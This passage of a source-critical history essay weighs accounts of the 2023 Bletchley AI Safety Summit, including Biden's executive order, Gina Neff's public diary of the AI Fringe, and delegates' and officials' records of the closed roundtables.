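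Later versions of the story dropped Reed's qualification. By 1 November, Fortune (2023) was reporting that the film had "helped inspire" Biden to sign. The same week, The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission* presented the film as the start of his concern about AI. Both articles relied on Reed's interview, so they add no evidence beyond it.

The film cannot have been what first drew Biden's attention to AI, because he was already working on the issue before it reached cinemas. His order cited three documents that predate the film's release: the AI Bill of Rights, a federal framework for managing AI risk, and a February 2023 order on racial equity. Zeke Miller (2023), in *Biden warns tech execs that they must 'address the risks to society'*, reported that Biden had discussed AI's dangers with his science advisers in early April. In June, also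 before the release, Biden met campaigners about AI in San Francisco.

It is harder to rule out that the film sharpened one part of the order, most likely the clause on models that evade human control through deception, which resembles the plot. But researchers and company heads had been warning about loss of control for months, and officials did not need a film to suggest it. Biden did not mention the film at the signing. He talked about a cloned version of his own voice and joked about wondering when he had said the words, which supports Reed's separate account of how voice cloning had alarmed him.

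Other insiders gave different accounts of the order's origins. Levy's WIRED profile of Biden's science adviser, *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (2024), opens with her carrying a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 to show the president what AI could do. Landers and Barr (2023) reported for ABC News, in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, that the former president had helped with the draft, according to unnamed aides. The two accounts are compatible, and each gives a large role to its subject. Prabhakar's demonstration was at least early enough to have influenced the order.

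### Did Washington upstage the summit?

The case that the United States upstaged Sunak's summit is mostly about timing. Biden signed his order two days before it opened. Sunak had announced on 26 October that Britain would create the world's first AI safety institute, and on 1 November the United States announced one too. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reported that Harris spoke away from the conference to get more press attention. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the Americans "definitely cut across the summit" and called their timing insensitive. Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023) reported that British executives and lawmakers also questioned the timing, partly because the embassy event might draw guests away from Bletchley.

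The American records show that the administration wanted to be seen as leading on AI. Before Biden signed the order, Harris told the audience that it was America "that will continue to lead on AI". The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), a fact sheet issued in London, presented her announcements as evidence of American leadership. Her aides also circulated favourable coverage in the White House's *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision for the Future*. This does not prove that the administration meant to embarrass Sunak, since American governments routinely talk about leadership. Harris did not hide her plans either, as *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (Allen, 2023) announced the London speech on 26 October.

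Officials on both sides denied any friction. An unnamed British official told Bloomberg that the Americans had given notice of their institute months earlier and had planned the announcement to coincide with the summit. The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle 'full spectrum'* quoted a Downing Street source who dismissed the idea of overshadowing. In the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023), Sunak told Harris that evening that her speech had been "incredibly significant", but he was hosting her in front of cameras and was unlikely to say anything else. The unnamed official's claim is more useful because advance notice should have left a record, although British officials had good reason to play down a snub.

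If the claim is true, Sunak promised the world's first institute knowing that an American one was days away, and he may have hurried to announce his before the Americans did.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit, took the opposite view. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he described Britain's initiative as a possible "forcing function" on the United States. *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'* (Stickings, 2023) likewise presented the American institute as following Sunak's.

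Boak and O'Brien reported that Biden and his aides met to finalise the order on Thursday 26 October, the day Sunak announced his institute and Harris's office announced her speech. Work on the order and the speech had therefore begun before Sunak spoke, so neither can have been a reply to him. Officials could still have hurried either one to be ready for the summit, whose date had been known for weeks. The order does not mention the American institute. Officials may have added the institute late, after hearing Sunak, or held it back so that Harris would have something new to announce in London, as the British official's account implies.

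Both readings can be true, because a summit can push a larger government to finish its plans, and those plans can then take attention from the summit. Sunak still got a good deal of coverage. Gill judged that America's "assertive positioning" could have made Britain look lightweight but that Sunak had reason to be pleased, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, an article for the Institute for Government, a British think tank.

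A researcher would need dated drafts of the order, showing when the Americans planned to sign it, to tell whether the summit hurried them. If the planned date became earlier after Britain scheduled the summit, that would support Martin. Judging whether they meant to overshadow Sunak would require the planning papers for Harris's trip, especially any British request to move the speech and the reply. Most of these are White House papers and are still closed, but the Commerce Department, which set up the American institute, is already subject to the US Freedom of Information Act. A request for its earliest document naming the institute could show whether the plan existed before 26 October, and so whether the British official was right.

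## Gina Neff's public diary of the summit week

Harris's embassy speech was one of many events in London that week that were about the Bletchley summit but not part of it. Gina Neff went to a good number of the others. She then ran Cambridge University's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, and she studies how digital technology changes work. In *AI Safety Summit Diary*, which ran to seven entries on the centre's website, Neff (2023) promised readers an insight into the conversations "emerging around this important event".

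| Day described (2023) | Posted | Where Neff was | Some of the people she names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 25 October | 26 October | Royal Society; Alan Turing Institute | Viscount Camrose, Ottoline Leyser, Marion Oswald |
| Thu 26 October | 27 October | Royal Society, for Sunak's speech; BBC | Sunak, Angela McLean, Hannah Fry |
| Mon 30 October | 31 October | AI Fringe; Chatham House; Guildhall | Harriet Harman, Linda Bonyo, Deborah Raji |
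| Tue 31 October | 1 November | AI Fringe; Google DeepMind | Chloe Smith, Michelle Donelan, Chris Meserole, Alondra Nelson |
| Wed 1 November | 2 November | BBC radio; AI Fringe; LBC | Emma Hardy, Jeni Tennison, Andrew Marr |
| Thu 2 November | 3 November | AI Fringe; Magdalene College, Cambridge; a dinner | Dorothy Chou, Andrew Strait, Raji |
| Fri 3 November | 9 November | Royal Society, for a UK–India meeting | Wendy Hall, Vidushi Marda |

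The first six entries went up the day after the events they describe, so they were written with little hindsight. However, each page, including the one dated 26 October, ends with links to all seven entries, so somebody edited the October pages in November or later. The added links are harmless, but the rest of the text may also have changed after the printed dates.

### Where Neff was during the summit

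Neff's diary covers the week of the summit but records no time inside Bletchley Park. On the first day, 1 November, she spoke on BBC Radio 4, chaired a panel at the AI Fringe and was on LBC in the evening. On the second, she returned to the Fringe, took a train to Cambridge, where Magdalene College admitted her as a fellow, and went back to London for dinner.

The official guest list fits with Neff's absence from the summit. It included neither the University of Cambridge nor the Minderoo Centre. It did include Responsible AI UK, a research programme whose strategy group Neff led. Because the list named only organisations, it could not rule her out on its own, but her timetable does. On the eve of the summit, she also wrote that she was pleased that two social scientists she admired, Genevieve Bell and Nelson, would be "in the room in Bletchley Park", which suggests she did not expect to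 be there herself.

Neff's diary records the week as a researcher in London lived it, when the summit was mostly a reason for panels, interviews and parties. She hardly tries to report what happened in the sessions, and she never mentions Biden's order, Harris's speech or the Bletchley Declaration, the text the governments agreed. For the sessions, historians need accounts from people who were there, such as the Oxford professor Margetts (2023), in *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit*.

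### The AI Fringe

Most of the diary takes place at the AI Fringe, a series of events that ran from 30 October to 3 November, mainly at the British Library. Smith (2023) writes in *AI Fringe* that the organisers ran it "completely independently" of the summit and wanted to give a platform to communities often left out of such discussions. The first day's theme was AI for everyone, and the second's was how to define AI safety in practice. Work, law and democracy came later in the week. Other institutions added their own events, including a free public debate on AI and good work co-hosted by the British Academy.

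Neff wrote that on Monday Bonyo, the founder of Lawyers Hub, described her own journey into Britain and asked about the other 10,000 African lawyers who could not get a visa. Colleagues from Responsible AI UK warned that discussions of responsible AI could ignore regional economies, and Martha Lane Fox, the host, gave an example from meetings in Doncaster. On Tuesday the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt said of frontier models that there was "nothing at home in the circuits". The sessions Neff attended on Wednesday and Thursday dealt with AI at work, including who was already losing out because of it. At Bletchley, only one of the four sessions on risk covered bias and inequality.

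Connected by Data's newsletter, *Data Policy Digest* (2023), independently supports Neff's order of events. It lists the same Monday sessions on the AI "hype cycle" and on AI widening social gaps, and the same talk by Leyser, which Neff admits she skipped to get to Chatham House. That admission suggests her diary is honest, since people who invent or pad a diary don't usually admit to missing things.

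The Fringe was organised independently of the government, but its speakers and backers overlapped with the summit's. Donelan opened it, and in *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe* she thanked Milltown Partners, the consultancy that organised it, and called such events "absolutely crucial" for letting wider society's voices be heard. Faculty, an AI company, promoted the series beforehand in *The first AI Fringe* (2023), and its chief executive spoke on the first day. Nick Clegg of Meta spoke on the second. Faculty and Meta also had places at Bletchley, but the union federations that wrote to Sunak did not.

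Ministers could therefore point to the Fringe as the place where the public was being heard. Donelan told the Fringe that some of the risks were already causing harm. But the summit's programme had been published two weeks earlier, and the Fringe, like the letter to Sunak, came too late to change the agenda.

AIhub's *AI Fringe 2024* (2024) reported that the Fringe returned for half a day in June 2024 alongside the Seoul summit. It returned again in February 2025 for the Paris summit.

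### "On the table"

Neff's main complaint, which she made repeatedly, was that the summit left out the policies people cared about. After Sunak's speech of 26 October, she wrote that Britain needed to build people's skills, strengthen its existing regulators and pass laws fit for the new problems, but that these policies were not "on the table" for the summit. On 1 November she told LBC's audience much the same about digital skills and working with AI tools.

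The diary is strong evidence that she held this view and put it to a large audience. Whether she was right is a separate question that requires checking two claims.

Neff was correct that the summit programme had no session on skills or on regulators' capacity. She also told Marr that people should look at what AI was doing to their information, jobs and communities. Her case is weaker there, because delegates had a session on AI's effects on society and the government's discussion paper covered the labour market. Leaving skills out of an international meeting also did not mean that ministers were ignoring them. Connected by Data lists a £118 million skills package among the announcements made just before the summit.

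Neff cites no survey for her other claim, which is about what people care about. Later evidence at least partly supports her. In experiments Hoes and Gilardi published in 2025, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. Evidence of public views was also available during the summit week, because Connected by Data had recruited 11 members of the public to follow the Fringe, and they had produced seven recommendations by the end of the week. On 1 November Neff chatted with Tennison, from the same organisation, about involving the public more, but Neff's entry mentions neither the panel nor the letter to Sunak that the organisation had helped to coordinate.

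Neff had used the phrase about something else before it appeared in the diary. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reports her remarks on a panel at the Royal Society on the evening of 25 October. She said that AI could create new monopolies and that a handful of firms might dictate the terms of the economy. "Those are questions that aren't on the table at the summit," she told the audience.

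Her own entry on that evening says that the panel discussed short-, medium- and long-term risks and that AI safety is not just a technical problem. It has nothing about monopolies, and neither do the other six. Between Wednesday's panel and Thursday's entry, the missing subject had changed from corporate power to skills and regulation. I can think of several innocent reasons for this, 

among them that skills led straight to her centre's latest policy briefing, which recommended tax breaks for companies that invest in them. The journalist was selecting too, and an article questioning the summit's priorities had every use for her sharpest remarks. But a historian with only the diary would take Neff for a milder critic than the one who spoke that night.

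Another panellist, Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI, also warned about a collapse of competition. His firm competed with the largest developers, so he had an interest in making that argument. The government's discussion paper for the summit listed concentrations of market power among the risks, according to the same report, but no session was devoted to the subject.

### Two evenings with Google DeepMind

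On Tuesday, after the second day of the Fringe, Neff went to what she calls the afterparty, at Google DeepMind's headquarters. Donelan spoke there, as did James Manyika, a senior Google executive. Two days later Chou, whom she describes as DeepMind's head of policy, and Aaron Rosenberg, a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures, invited her to dinner. She describes the guests as a small group of people in AI policy who had attended the summit and the Fringe. They included Raji, who had argued for attention to present errors at the first Senate forum, and Strait, of the Ada Lovelace Institute.

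These passages suggest that the people inside Bletchley and those left out were not entirely separate camps. Neff was not invited to the summit, but within a few days she had sat with the AI minister, heard the technology secretary at a private party and dined with a frontier developer's policy chief. In the green room on Thursday she also talked to Smith, who had attended the May meeting in Downing Street as technology secretary but whom Neff identifies only as an MP. Being left off the guest list was a much smaller setback for Neff, a Cambridge professor, than for Bonyo's 10,000 lawyers.

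The Citizens, whose researchers mapped the taskforce advisers' ties, could have linked Neff to DeepMind on this evidence. The link would have shown little, because she had left corporate power out of the diary five days before the party and repeated her criticism of the summit on LBC the evening after it.

No other public record of the party seems to have surfaced. Connected by Data lists Donelan's speeches at the Fringe and at a Guildhall dinner but not her speech at the party. However, its compiler was collecting recordings, transcripts and documents, and a private party might leave none. Neff's account is probably reliable, because she posted it the next day, when the hosts and several guests could have contradicted it. Donelan's published returns of meetings and hospitality for that quarter might confirm it.

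### Slips, silences and a broadcast

At the party Neff met Meserole, who, she writes, had just left Brookings, a Washington think tank, to run the "Foundation Model Forum". The correct name is the Frontier Model Forum, as its *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* shows. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) dates his appointment to 25 October, six days before the party. Neff was right about the man, his old employer and his new job, but she may well have confused the forum's name with that of Britain's taskforce, which was called the Foundation Model Taskforce until September.

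Chou's title is uncertain too. Outset Capital and Generally Intelligent's *Fireside Chat*, a notice for a talk in San Francisco, lists her as DeepMind's head of public affairs. She may have changed jobs, or Neff may have given her title imprecisely. Either way, the diary is more reliable on whom Neff met than on the names of their organisations and posts.

The entry for 1 November is the easiest to check because it cites two broadcasts. LBC's *Tonight with Andrew Marr 01/11* (2023) confirms that Neff was a guest that evening and that Paul Scully, the minister she says Marr interviewed before her, was on the same programme. BBC's *AI and child sexual abuse, Alex O’Brien, Molly Manning Walker* (2023) confirms her appearance on Woman's Hour that morning, along with the presenter, subject and other guest she names. So she is reliable on where she was, with whom and on what subject.

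The broadcasters' pages do not confirm what anyone said. Neff writes that Marr told her she had given him a "prickle of optimism" about the future of AI. The Minderoo Centre repeats the phrase in its notice of the interview, but much of that notice matches the diary almost word for word, so the two count as one source. They give different start times for the interview, 14 minutes 7 seconds and 14 minutes 56 seconds. The remark can be confirmed only from the recording, which LBC put online.

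Neff's omissions are harder to spot than her mistakes. Donelan gave the speech that opened the Fringe on Monday morning and another at the Guildhall dinner that night. Neff attended both events but mentions neither speech, so an event's absence from her diary is not evidence that it did not happen.

### Writing for readers the next morning

Neff uses the word "brilliant" six times in seven entries and "incredible" three times. She calls Wendy Hall, who co-chaired the UK–India meeting, "an absolute legend". She describes nobody behaving badly and no conversation ending in disagreement. The entries also advertise a forthcoming event, a past report on police facial recognition and lists of sessions that "our team recommend". That phrase suggests colleagues helped with the text. The centre then posted separate notices of her broadcasts, so a single interview could appear on two pages of its website.

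Richard Crossman's diary, published after his death in 1974, is a useful contrast. Crossman, a minister in Harold Wilson's Labour governments of the 1960s, dictated it mostly at weekends and meant to publish it after leaving office. When his publishers went ahead, the Attorney General asked the courts to stop them because Crossman had recorded what ministers said in cabinet and what civil servants advised. The court refused, and the first volume of *The Diaries of a Cabinet Minister* appeared in 1975. Early in it he compares his ministerial office to a padded cell and describes his battles with Evelyn Sharp, the department's most senior official, who had retired by the time the book came out.

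The people in Neff's diary could read about themselves the next morning, and she had to keep working with them. Leyser, for instance, ran UK Research and Innovation, the public body that funds Responsible AI UK. Neff could not be rude about a funder, as she might have been in a private diary. She was also speaking for her staff, because she headed a centre and was writing on its website.

Crossman also wrote for readers, though later ones, and he wanted to prove a theory about how much power prime ministers had gained over their cabinets, so his diary is not simply more truthful than Neff's. He often dictated entries several days late, whereas Neff usually published within a day. Historians can check his account against the cabinet minutes, which are now open, and against the diaries that Barbara Castle and Tony Benn kept of the same governments. Neff's readers could correct her at once,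 which made it risky for her to misreport a meeting and easy to leave out a quarrel.

Neff writes that everyone at the dinner on 2 November agreed the summit and the Fringe showed how much work remained, which hardly anyone could dispute. The day before, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), from campaigners and researchers at Bletchley, had urged governments to regulate established harms instead of focusing narrowly on frontier models. Strait worked for that institute, and his host worked for a company that builds such models. Neff doesn't say whether anyone brought this up, though Crossman probably would have recorded it.

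## Accounts from inside Bletchley Park

Neff followed the summit from London. Reporters could enter Bletchley Park, but according to Computer Weekly the organisers kept them out of the roundtables, the eight closed discussions that took up much of the first day, 1 November. The main evidence of what delegates said in them comes from accounts that some delegates published afterwards and summaries that the British government issued the same day.

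Four delegates published fairly full accounts within about two weeks. Margetts, of the Oxford Internet Institute, posted her reflections on its website. Ciaran Martin, the former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, wrote an essay for the Blavatnik School of Government, also at Oxford. *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* is a video by Schaake, with a transcript from the news company GZERO Media. *UK AI Safety Summit* is a post on the website of Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups. The writer says she chaired the roundtable on national policy, and the official summaries name Rebecca Finlay as its chair.

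| Author | Role | Days attended | Written (2023) | Verdict on the balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Margetts | Delegate; Oxford professor who also ran the Alan Turing Institute's public policy programme | First | 15 November | Focus narrow, but the day felt important |
| Ciaran Martin | Delegate; Oxford professor | First | Probably 6–12 November | "Doomer-ism" dominated some discussions, "by no means all" |
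| Marietje Schaake | Roundtable chair; Stanford fellow, former member of the European Parliament | First, perhaps both | Probably 6–12 November | "A lot of room" for known and current risks |
| Rebecca Finlay | Roundtable chair; head of the Partnership on AI | First, perhaps both | Probably 6–12 November | Delegates resisted choosing between current and future harms |

Only Margetts's account is dated. Martin and Schaake both say the summit was "last week", and Finlay says the same of the executive order Biden signed on 30 October. All four therefore had several days to read the newspapers before writing. Margetts and Martin both respond to the complaint that Biden had upstaged Sunak, which came from headlines rather than anything they saw in a roundtable. Margetts also says the order came the day before the summit, but it came two days before.

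### How far the verdicts conflict

Margetts wrote that the summit's narrow focus on existential risk had "initially depressed my expectations" before she arrived. The day still felt important to her because of the range of governments and companies there, some meaningful discussion at the roundtables, and the chance for senior people to make useful contacts. She also wrote that delegates had discussed much of the existing work on issues such as bias, online safety and accountability, so she did not find that the summit had ignored present harms.

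Martin saw "a very polite but fundamental disagreement" about what the danger was. He described three groups. The doomers feared that AI might wipe out humanity, and the optimists thought its downsides were fairly mild. The third group, in which he included himself, saw a series of separate and manageable problems, from biased public services to easier access to biological weapons. He called this group the "securo-pragmatists", "for want of a better term". On 3 November he had described only two groups, writing in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023) that the tension between doomers and optimists was "very much in evidence at Bletchley". He may have noticed the third group at the summit, or he may have identified it while writing the essay.

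Martin's evidence is also lopsided. The only people he names as arguing a position at Bletchley are two optimists from Meta, Yann LeCun and Nick Clegg. For the doomers' case, he relies on speeches and interviews Stuart Russell gave before the summit. He may have been protecting people who spoke in private, but readers cannot check who dominated which discussion.

He is a former senior security official, and he writes that a decade or two ago governments worried, "in good faith but quite wrongly", about a "Cyber 9/11", and so paid less attention to the flawed software behind everyday data theft. This is the distraction argument again, but unlike surveys of the public, it is a claim about what governments did. It concerns a different technology, though, and he gives no budgets or dates to support it and does not say whether he saw the diversion himself.

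Schaake gave the most favourable account of how the summit treated present harms. She said people had asked beforehand whether the government leaned too far towards effective altruism and existential risk. But the programme, she said, left a lot of room for known risks such as discrimination and disinformation. She hoped that worried civil society leaders would feel "a little bit more reassured".

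This is harder to reconcile with the statement Schaake had signed the previous week, on 1 November, in which civil society delegates, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute, called for regulation of established harms. The twelve signatories also objected to treating a narrow section of the AI industry as the main experts on risk, and wrote of the first day that governments "must do better than today's discussions suggest". Schaake could hold both views, since the statement is largely about laws and invitations, while her video is about what delegates discussed. The two also had different audiences. A joint statement is a bargaining document, and the signatories must have agreed at least some of its text in advance, whereas she introduced the video as a fun look behind the scenes.

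Finlay reported "a clear recognition" in her roundtable that people should not have to choose between current and future harms. This is compatible with all the other verdicts, partly because it is so general that people could agree with it without saying which should get the money.

Several delegates were comparing the summit with what they had feared. Poppy Gustafsson, the head of the cyber security company Darktrace, told The Independent that the discussions had avoided killer robots and been more "measured" than she had expected. *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who attended both days, welcomed what she saw as a late widening of the agenda. In September the government had proposed to leave bias to other bodies. A delegate who expected no discussion of bias would have found even one session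 generous, so such comparisons are weak evidence of how time at the summit was divided.

### Who sat in which room

The programme the UK government published in October had two rounds of four roundtables, the first on risks and the second on what different groups should do about them. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit's day one agenda revealed* (2023) described the opening sessions as parallel. Margetts counted 35 delegates at each table, which makes 140 across four tables, close to the government's total of about 150 people at the summit. On these figures, nearly everyone was in a roundtable during each round, and each delegate joined one discussion of risks and one of responses.

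A single witness therefore heard at most a quarter of each round. If a session had lasted two hours, the 35 people in it would have had less than three and a half minutes each to speak. Many of them must have said little or nothing, and a witness's impression would have depended on the few who spoke most.

Schaake chaired the only risk roundtable devoted to effects on society, though she does not tell viewers this. As examples of the known risks that delegates discussed, she names civil rights, human rights and threats to democracy, all of which appear in the summary of that roundtable. When she says the programme left a lot of room for present harms, she is probably describing her own roundtable accurately and generalising to the whole programme.

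Finlay's room is also known, at least for the second round. Margetts probably spent that round at the table on international action, since she remembers people arguing for at least eight different organisations, including the UN, UNESCO and the OECD, to take the lead. That was the table's subject, though it could have come up elsewhere. Her post doesn't show which risk roundtable she attended.

Martin's roundtables are the hardest to identify. He argues that AI systems should be "secure by design", and the summary of the roundtable on developers' policies includes the same words, but the phrase is too common in British cyber security to show that he was there. If the organisers had assigned people to the risk roundtables at random, the chance that both he and Margetts missed Schaake's would have been about 56 per cent (three quarters times three quarters). Assignments were surely not random,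 and if the organisers put Martin, a former head of cyber security, at the roundtable on misuse, it is even more likely that he heard more about catastrophe than Schaake did.

So the four verdicts could all be honest and fairly accurate. Martin's is the most careful, because a person who sat in two rooms and asked colleagues about the others would report "some" discussions but not all. The seating plan would settle much of this. It is a single document, so it would suit a freedom of information request, though the department might remove some names.

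Delegates heard the opening speeches together, so their accounts of these are easier to compare. Margetts found it jarring that speakers kept repeating that "science fiction has become science fact". Hogarth spoke of experts who feared "catastrophic consequences", according to Computer Weekly, but he also said that beliefs "in this room" about how certain and severe the risks were varied widely. His remark is good evidence for Martin's claim that there was no consensus, because Hogarth was himself worried about such outcomes and describing one would have suited him.

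### The official summaries

The chairs reported back in a livestream at the end of the day, and the UK government published a page or so of notes from all eight roundtables in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). In an introductory note, the government describes these as points "discussed with the Chairs", which suggests that officials and chairs settled the wording together. It adds that it published them as host and not as government policy.

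The last column of the table below is a judgement about which frame prevails in each summary. The seventh judgement is the most debatable, because one of that summary's three priorities is to narrow global inequality.

| Roundtable | Chair | A point from the summary | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | Today's best models make attacks "slightly easier" for unskilled people | Frontier risk |
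| 2. Leaps in capability | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released | Frontier risk |
| 3. Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | Current models pose no existential risk, but future ones might | Frontier risk |
| 4. Effects on society | Schaake | Existing rules and tools need better use | Present harms |
| 5. Developers' policies | Michelle Donelan, UK technology secretary | Companies must improve their policies in "months, not years" | Frontier risk |
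| 6. National policy | Finlay | Governments should address existing as well as emerging risks | Both |
| 7. International action | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Countries should coordinate research and testing | Mostly frontier risk |
| 8. Science | Angela McLean, UK chief scientific adviser | Models need off-switches; existing risks need study | Both |

By this count, five of the eight summaries are mainly about frontier risk, one is mainly about present harms, and two give space to both. This supports Martin's "some but not all" better than Schaake's "a lot of room". However, the summaries don't show how long delegates discussed each topic. A delegate at the table on misuse could have spent the session objecting to facial recognition without it appearing in the notes.

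The summary of Schaake's roundtable, which the UK government published under her name, begins by calling the effects of today's frontier AI on society "an existential threat" to democracy, to people's rights, and to fairness and equality. Harris, speaking at the US Embassy that day, applied the same word to present harms. Delegates may have used it in the session, or Schaake may have chosen it when she agreed the notes. The government's own overall summary, which it published as chair the following day, used a weaker word, reporting participants' suggestion that such risks pose an "urgent" threat to democracy, human rights and equality.

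The October programme listed bias among the subjects for this roundtable, but the description printed above the published summary leaves it out. Officials had added bias to the agenda as a risk, yet the word appears only once in all eight summaries, in a point about using AI to solve global problems such as "societal bias". Fairness and equality are still there, so the change may have been careless editing.

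The third roundtable's summary suggests that governments might soon consider greater restrictions on some frontier development, "or potentially even a pause". The Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a pause in March, was on the guest list, but the summary does not record who raised the idea or how many supported it. None of the four delegates mentions a pause. The nearest outside support is Perrigo's report of a press conference at which Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, opposed a pause for now but said he did not rule one out within about five years.

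The summaries are weakest on disagreement. Margetts heard advocates for at least eight organisations, and wrote that "real international co-operation will mean making choices". The summary of the roundtable on international action leaves out this contest and records only that people could pursue the priorities in "a range of multilateral fora". McLean's notes include a little of the friction, in a call for scientists to discuss the open release of models "but not too heatedly". Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, also told Perrigo that delegates still differed over open models, and that the summit had not given them enough time to find more common ground.

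Computer Weekly also reported some of what McLean said about her roundtable on the livestream, including that she had left inclusivity until last "because it's the most important". The published notes also put it last but omit her explanation, so most readers would take it for the least important point. The two versions also differ on who must prove that a system is safe. In Computer Weekly's paraphrase, suppliers and scientists share the burden, while in the notes it falls on vendors, and scientists design the tests. The notes are more likely to be right, since a reporter following a livestream could easily merge the two roles.

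### Which accounts are independent

Schaake and Finlay each described the same session twice, once in the official notes and once for their own audiences. Schaake's video and the fourth summary agree that delegates talked about threats to democracy, but Schaake is the source of both, so neither independently confirms the other. Finlay wrote that she had "set out 6 critical takeaways" from her roundtable, and the official summary of it has six points, so the notes are probably her list, perhaps with officials' edits. Her remark about not choosing between regulation and innovation closely follows one of the six points. Press reports that quote the livestream add a third version from the same people.

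Neither Margetts nor Martin chaired anything, so their accounts are the better check on the summaries. Both worked at Oxford and may have compared notes, but their accounts differ in emphasis, as those of separate witnesses usually do. The accounts share little beyond a dislike of Sunak's interview with Elon Musk and a defence of the summit against the charge that America had upstaged it.

The other useful check on the official notes is what the Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, told reporters on the day. She said that companies had in effect admitted to making products without knowing exactly what they do, and she compared their safety policies to schoolchildren marking their own homework. The roundtables had convinced her that governments needed to regulate quickly. According to Donelan's summary of the session on developers' policies, companies "are making significant progress",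 but their policies need to go further and cannot replace regulation. The two accounts therefore differ mostly in tone, though a reader with only the official notes would not guess that a minister had left so unimpressed. There is no evidence that van Huffelen was at Donelan's table, and several tables may have discussed company policies.

With the repeated witnesses counted once, the evidence is strong on a few points:

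- China took part in public. Margetts, Martin and Schaake all mention it, and so does the Chinese state news agency, in Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.
- Delegates discussed present harms as well as frontier risk. Schaake, Finlay, Margetts and Kak support this from different positions.
- Too few people from outside government and industry were there. Van Huffelen wanted trade unions and ordinary people at future summits. Vidushi Marda, a delegate based in Bangalore, asked Perrigo why most of the civil society delegates were American or British.

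Other claims rest on one person's account. Only Martin reports that fear of catastrophe dominated particular discussions, and only Schaake reports that veteran researchers were "a little bit starstruck" to share a platform with ministers. Schaake also said that job losses "barely got mentioned". The eight summaries give this some support, since none mentions jobs or employment and she had no hand in seven of them. Margetts's claim to be one of very few academics present is doubtful, because the UK government's list of attendees includes 17 universities or parts of universities, three of them at Oxford. These are still a small share of the 120 organisations and foreign governments listed.

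### How the accounts changed in other hands

Within weeks, writers who had not been in the roundtables were quoting these accounts, sometimes with changed wording. The Oxford page of 3 November carried comments from 15 academics without indicating which of them had been at Bletchley. Lulu Shi, a lecturer in education, wrote there that social justice had at no point been at the centre of "the AI discussion", which could mean the whole year's debate. In *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), an article in Science in Parliament by one of the university's communications managers, the same complaint is about "the discussion during the summit". Shi may have approved the new wording, but it reads like an attendee's testimony and, unlike the original, conflicts with the summary of Schaake's roundtable.

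The same magazine article changed Martin's "good initiative" to "important initiative". It quoted Margetts's criticism of the Musk interview but left out her view that the summit was "definite progress". It also repeated her description of Sunak as a head of state, although Britain's head of state is the monarch.

Michael Frank of CSIS, the Washington think tank, made a different mistake with the summaries when he wrote that delegates had "resolved to define" a set of decisions that nobody should hand to AI. The first day's roundtables passed no resolutions, and his claim rests on a sentence from the notes of one roundtable of about 35 people. Those notes record only that such decisions exist and that society should work through how to avoid relying on AI too much.

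### Whose accounts are missing

Forty industry organisations were on the guest list, half of them with headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Almost no one from these organisations has described the closed sessions at length. Gustafsson, Suleyman and Connor Leahy of the safety company Conjecture spoke to reporters. Leahy, who warned loudly of existential threats, told Perrigo that Britain had done "something really phenomenal". Staff of the largest laboratories had good reason to stay quiet, since competitors, regulators and journalists would have read whatever they wrote. The lack of company accounts especially affects van Huffelen's story, because it describes what companies said in unflattering terms and there is no company version to compare it with.

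The Chinese record is even thinner. Xinhua reported the official line, that the delegation called for cooperation and a larger voice for developing countries. Britain did not list China among the participants on the second day, but China's science ministry later said that its vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, was there (The Japan Times, 2023). *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023) notes the same omission, but does not say whether Trisha Ray or Wendy Hall, who appears in Neff's diary, attended. The closest thing to a Chinese account of a roundtable is the English summary, on a British government website, of the one Yi Zeng chaired.

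The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced the origins of CnAISDA, a Chinese body for AI safety, and cited the presence of leading Chinese figures at Bletchley as one step in a long growth of interest. Chinese delegates' private reports home would be the best test of this claim about what the summit led to in China. Cuéllar, Carnegie's president at the time of the summit, chaired its seventh roundtable, so even this research has a link to the event.

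Delegates from Africa and other poorer regions have also left few accounts. Toyosi Akerele-Ogunsiji, whose Lagos organisation Rise Networks was on the guest list, is an exception. *Of Guardrails, Sandboxes & Human Centred Artificial Intelligence* (Akerele-Ogunsiji, 2024) offers lessons from Bletchley for Africa and defines AI safety as managing the risks of using AI. The definition does not include the word "frontier", so it would cover the simple systems that the summit's organisers had set aside.

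British officials presumably took the fullest notes, but these are not public. What ministers said in public varied with the audience. On the eve of the summit, Donelan told guests at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was "missing out on all these incredible opportunities". Perrigo quoted the speech, which also confirms Neff's diary entry about the party. The next day Donelan chaired the roundtable on how developers should limit the dangers of their models. On 13 November she discussed the summit in Washington with Chinasa Okolo, who had signed the critical statement by civil society delegates. The transcript of that event, Brookings' *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023), is marked as uncorrected, which makes it awkward to quote but also means that nobody has revised it.

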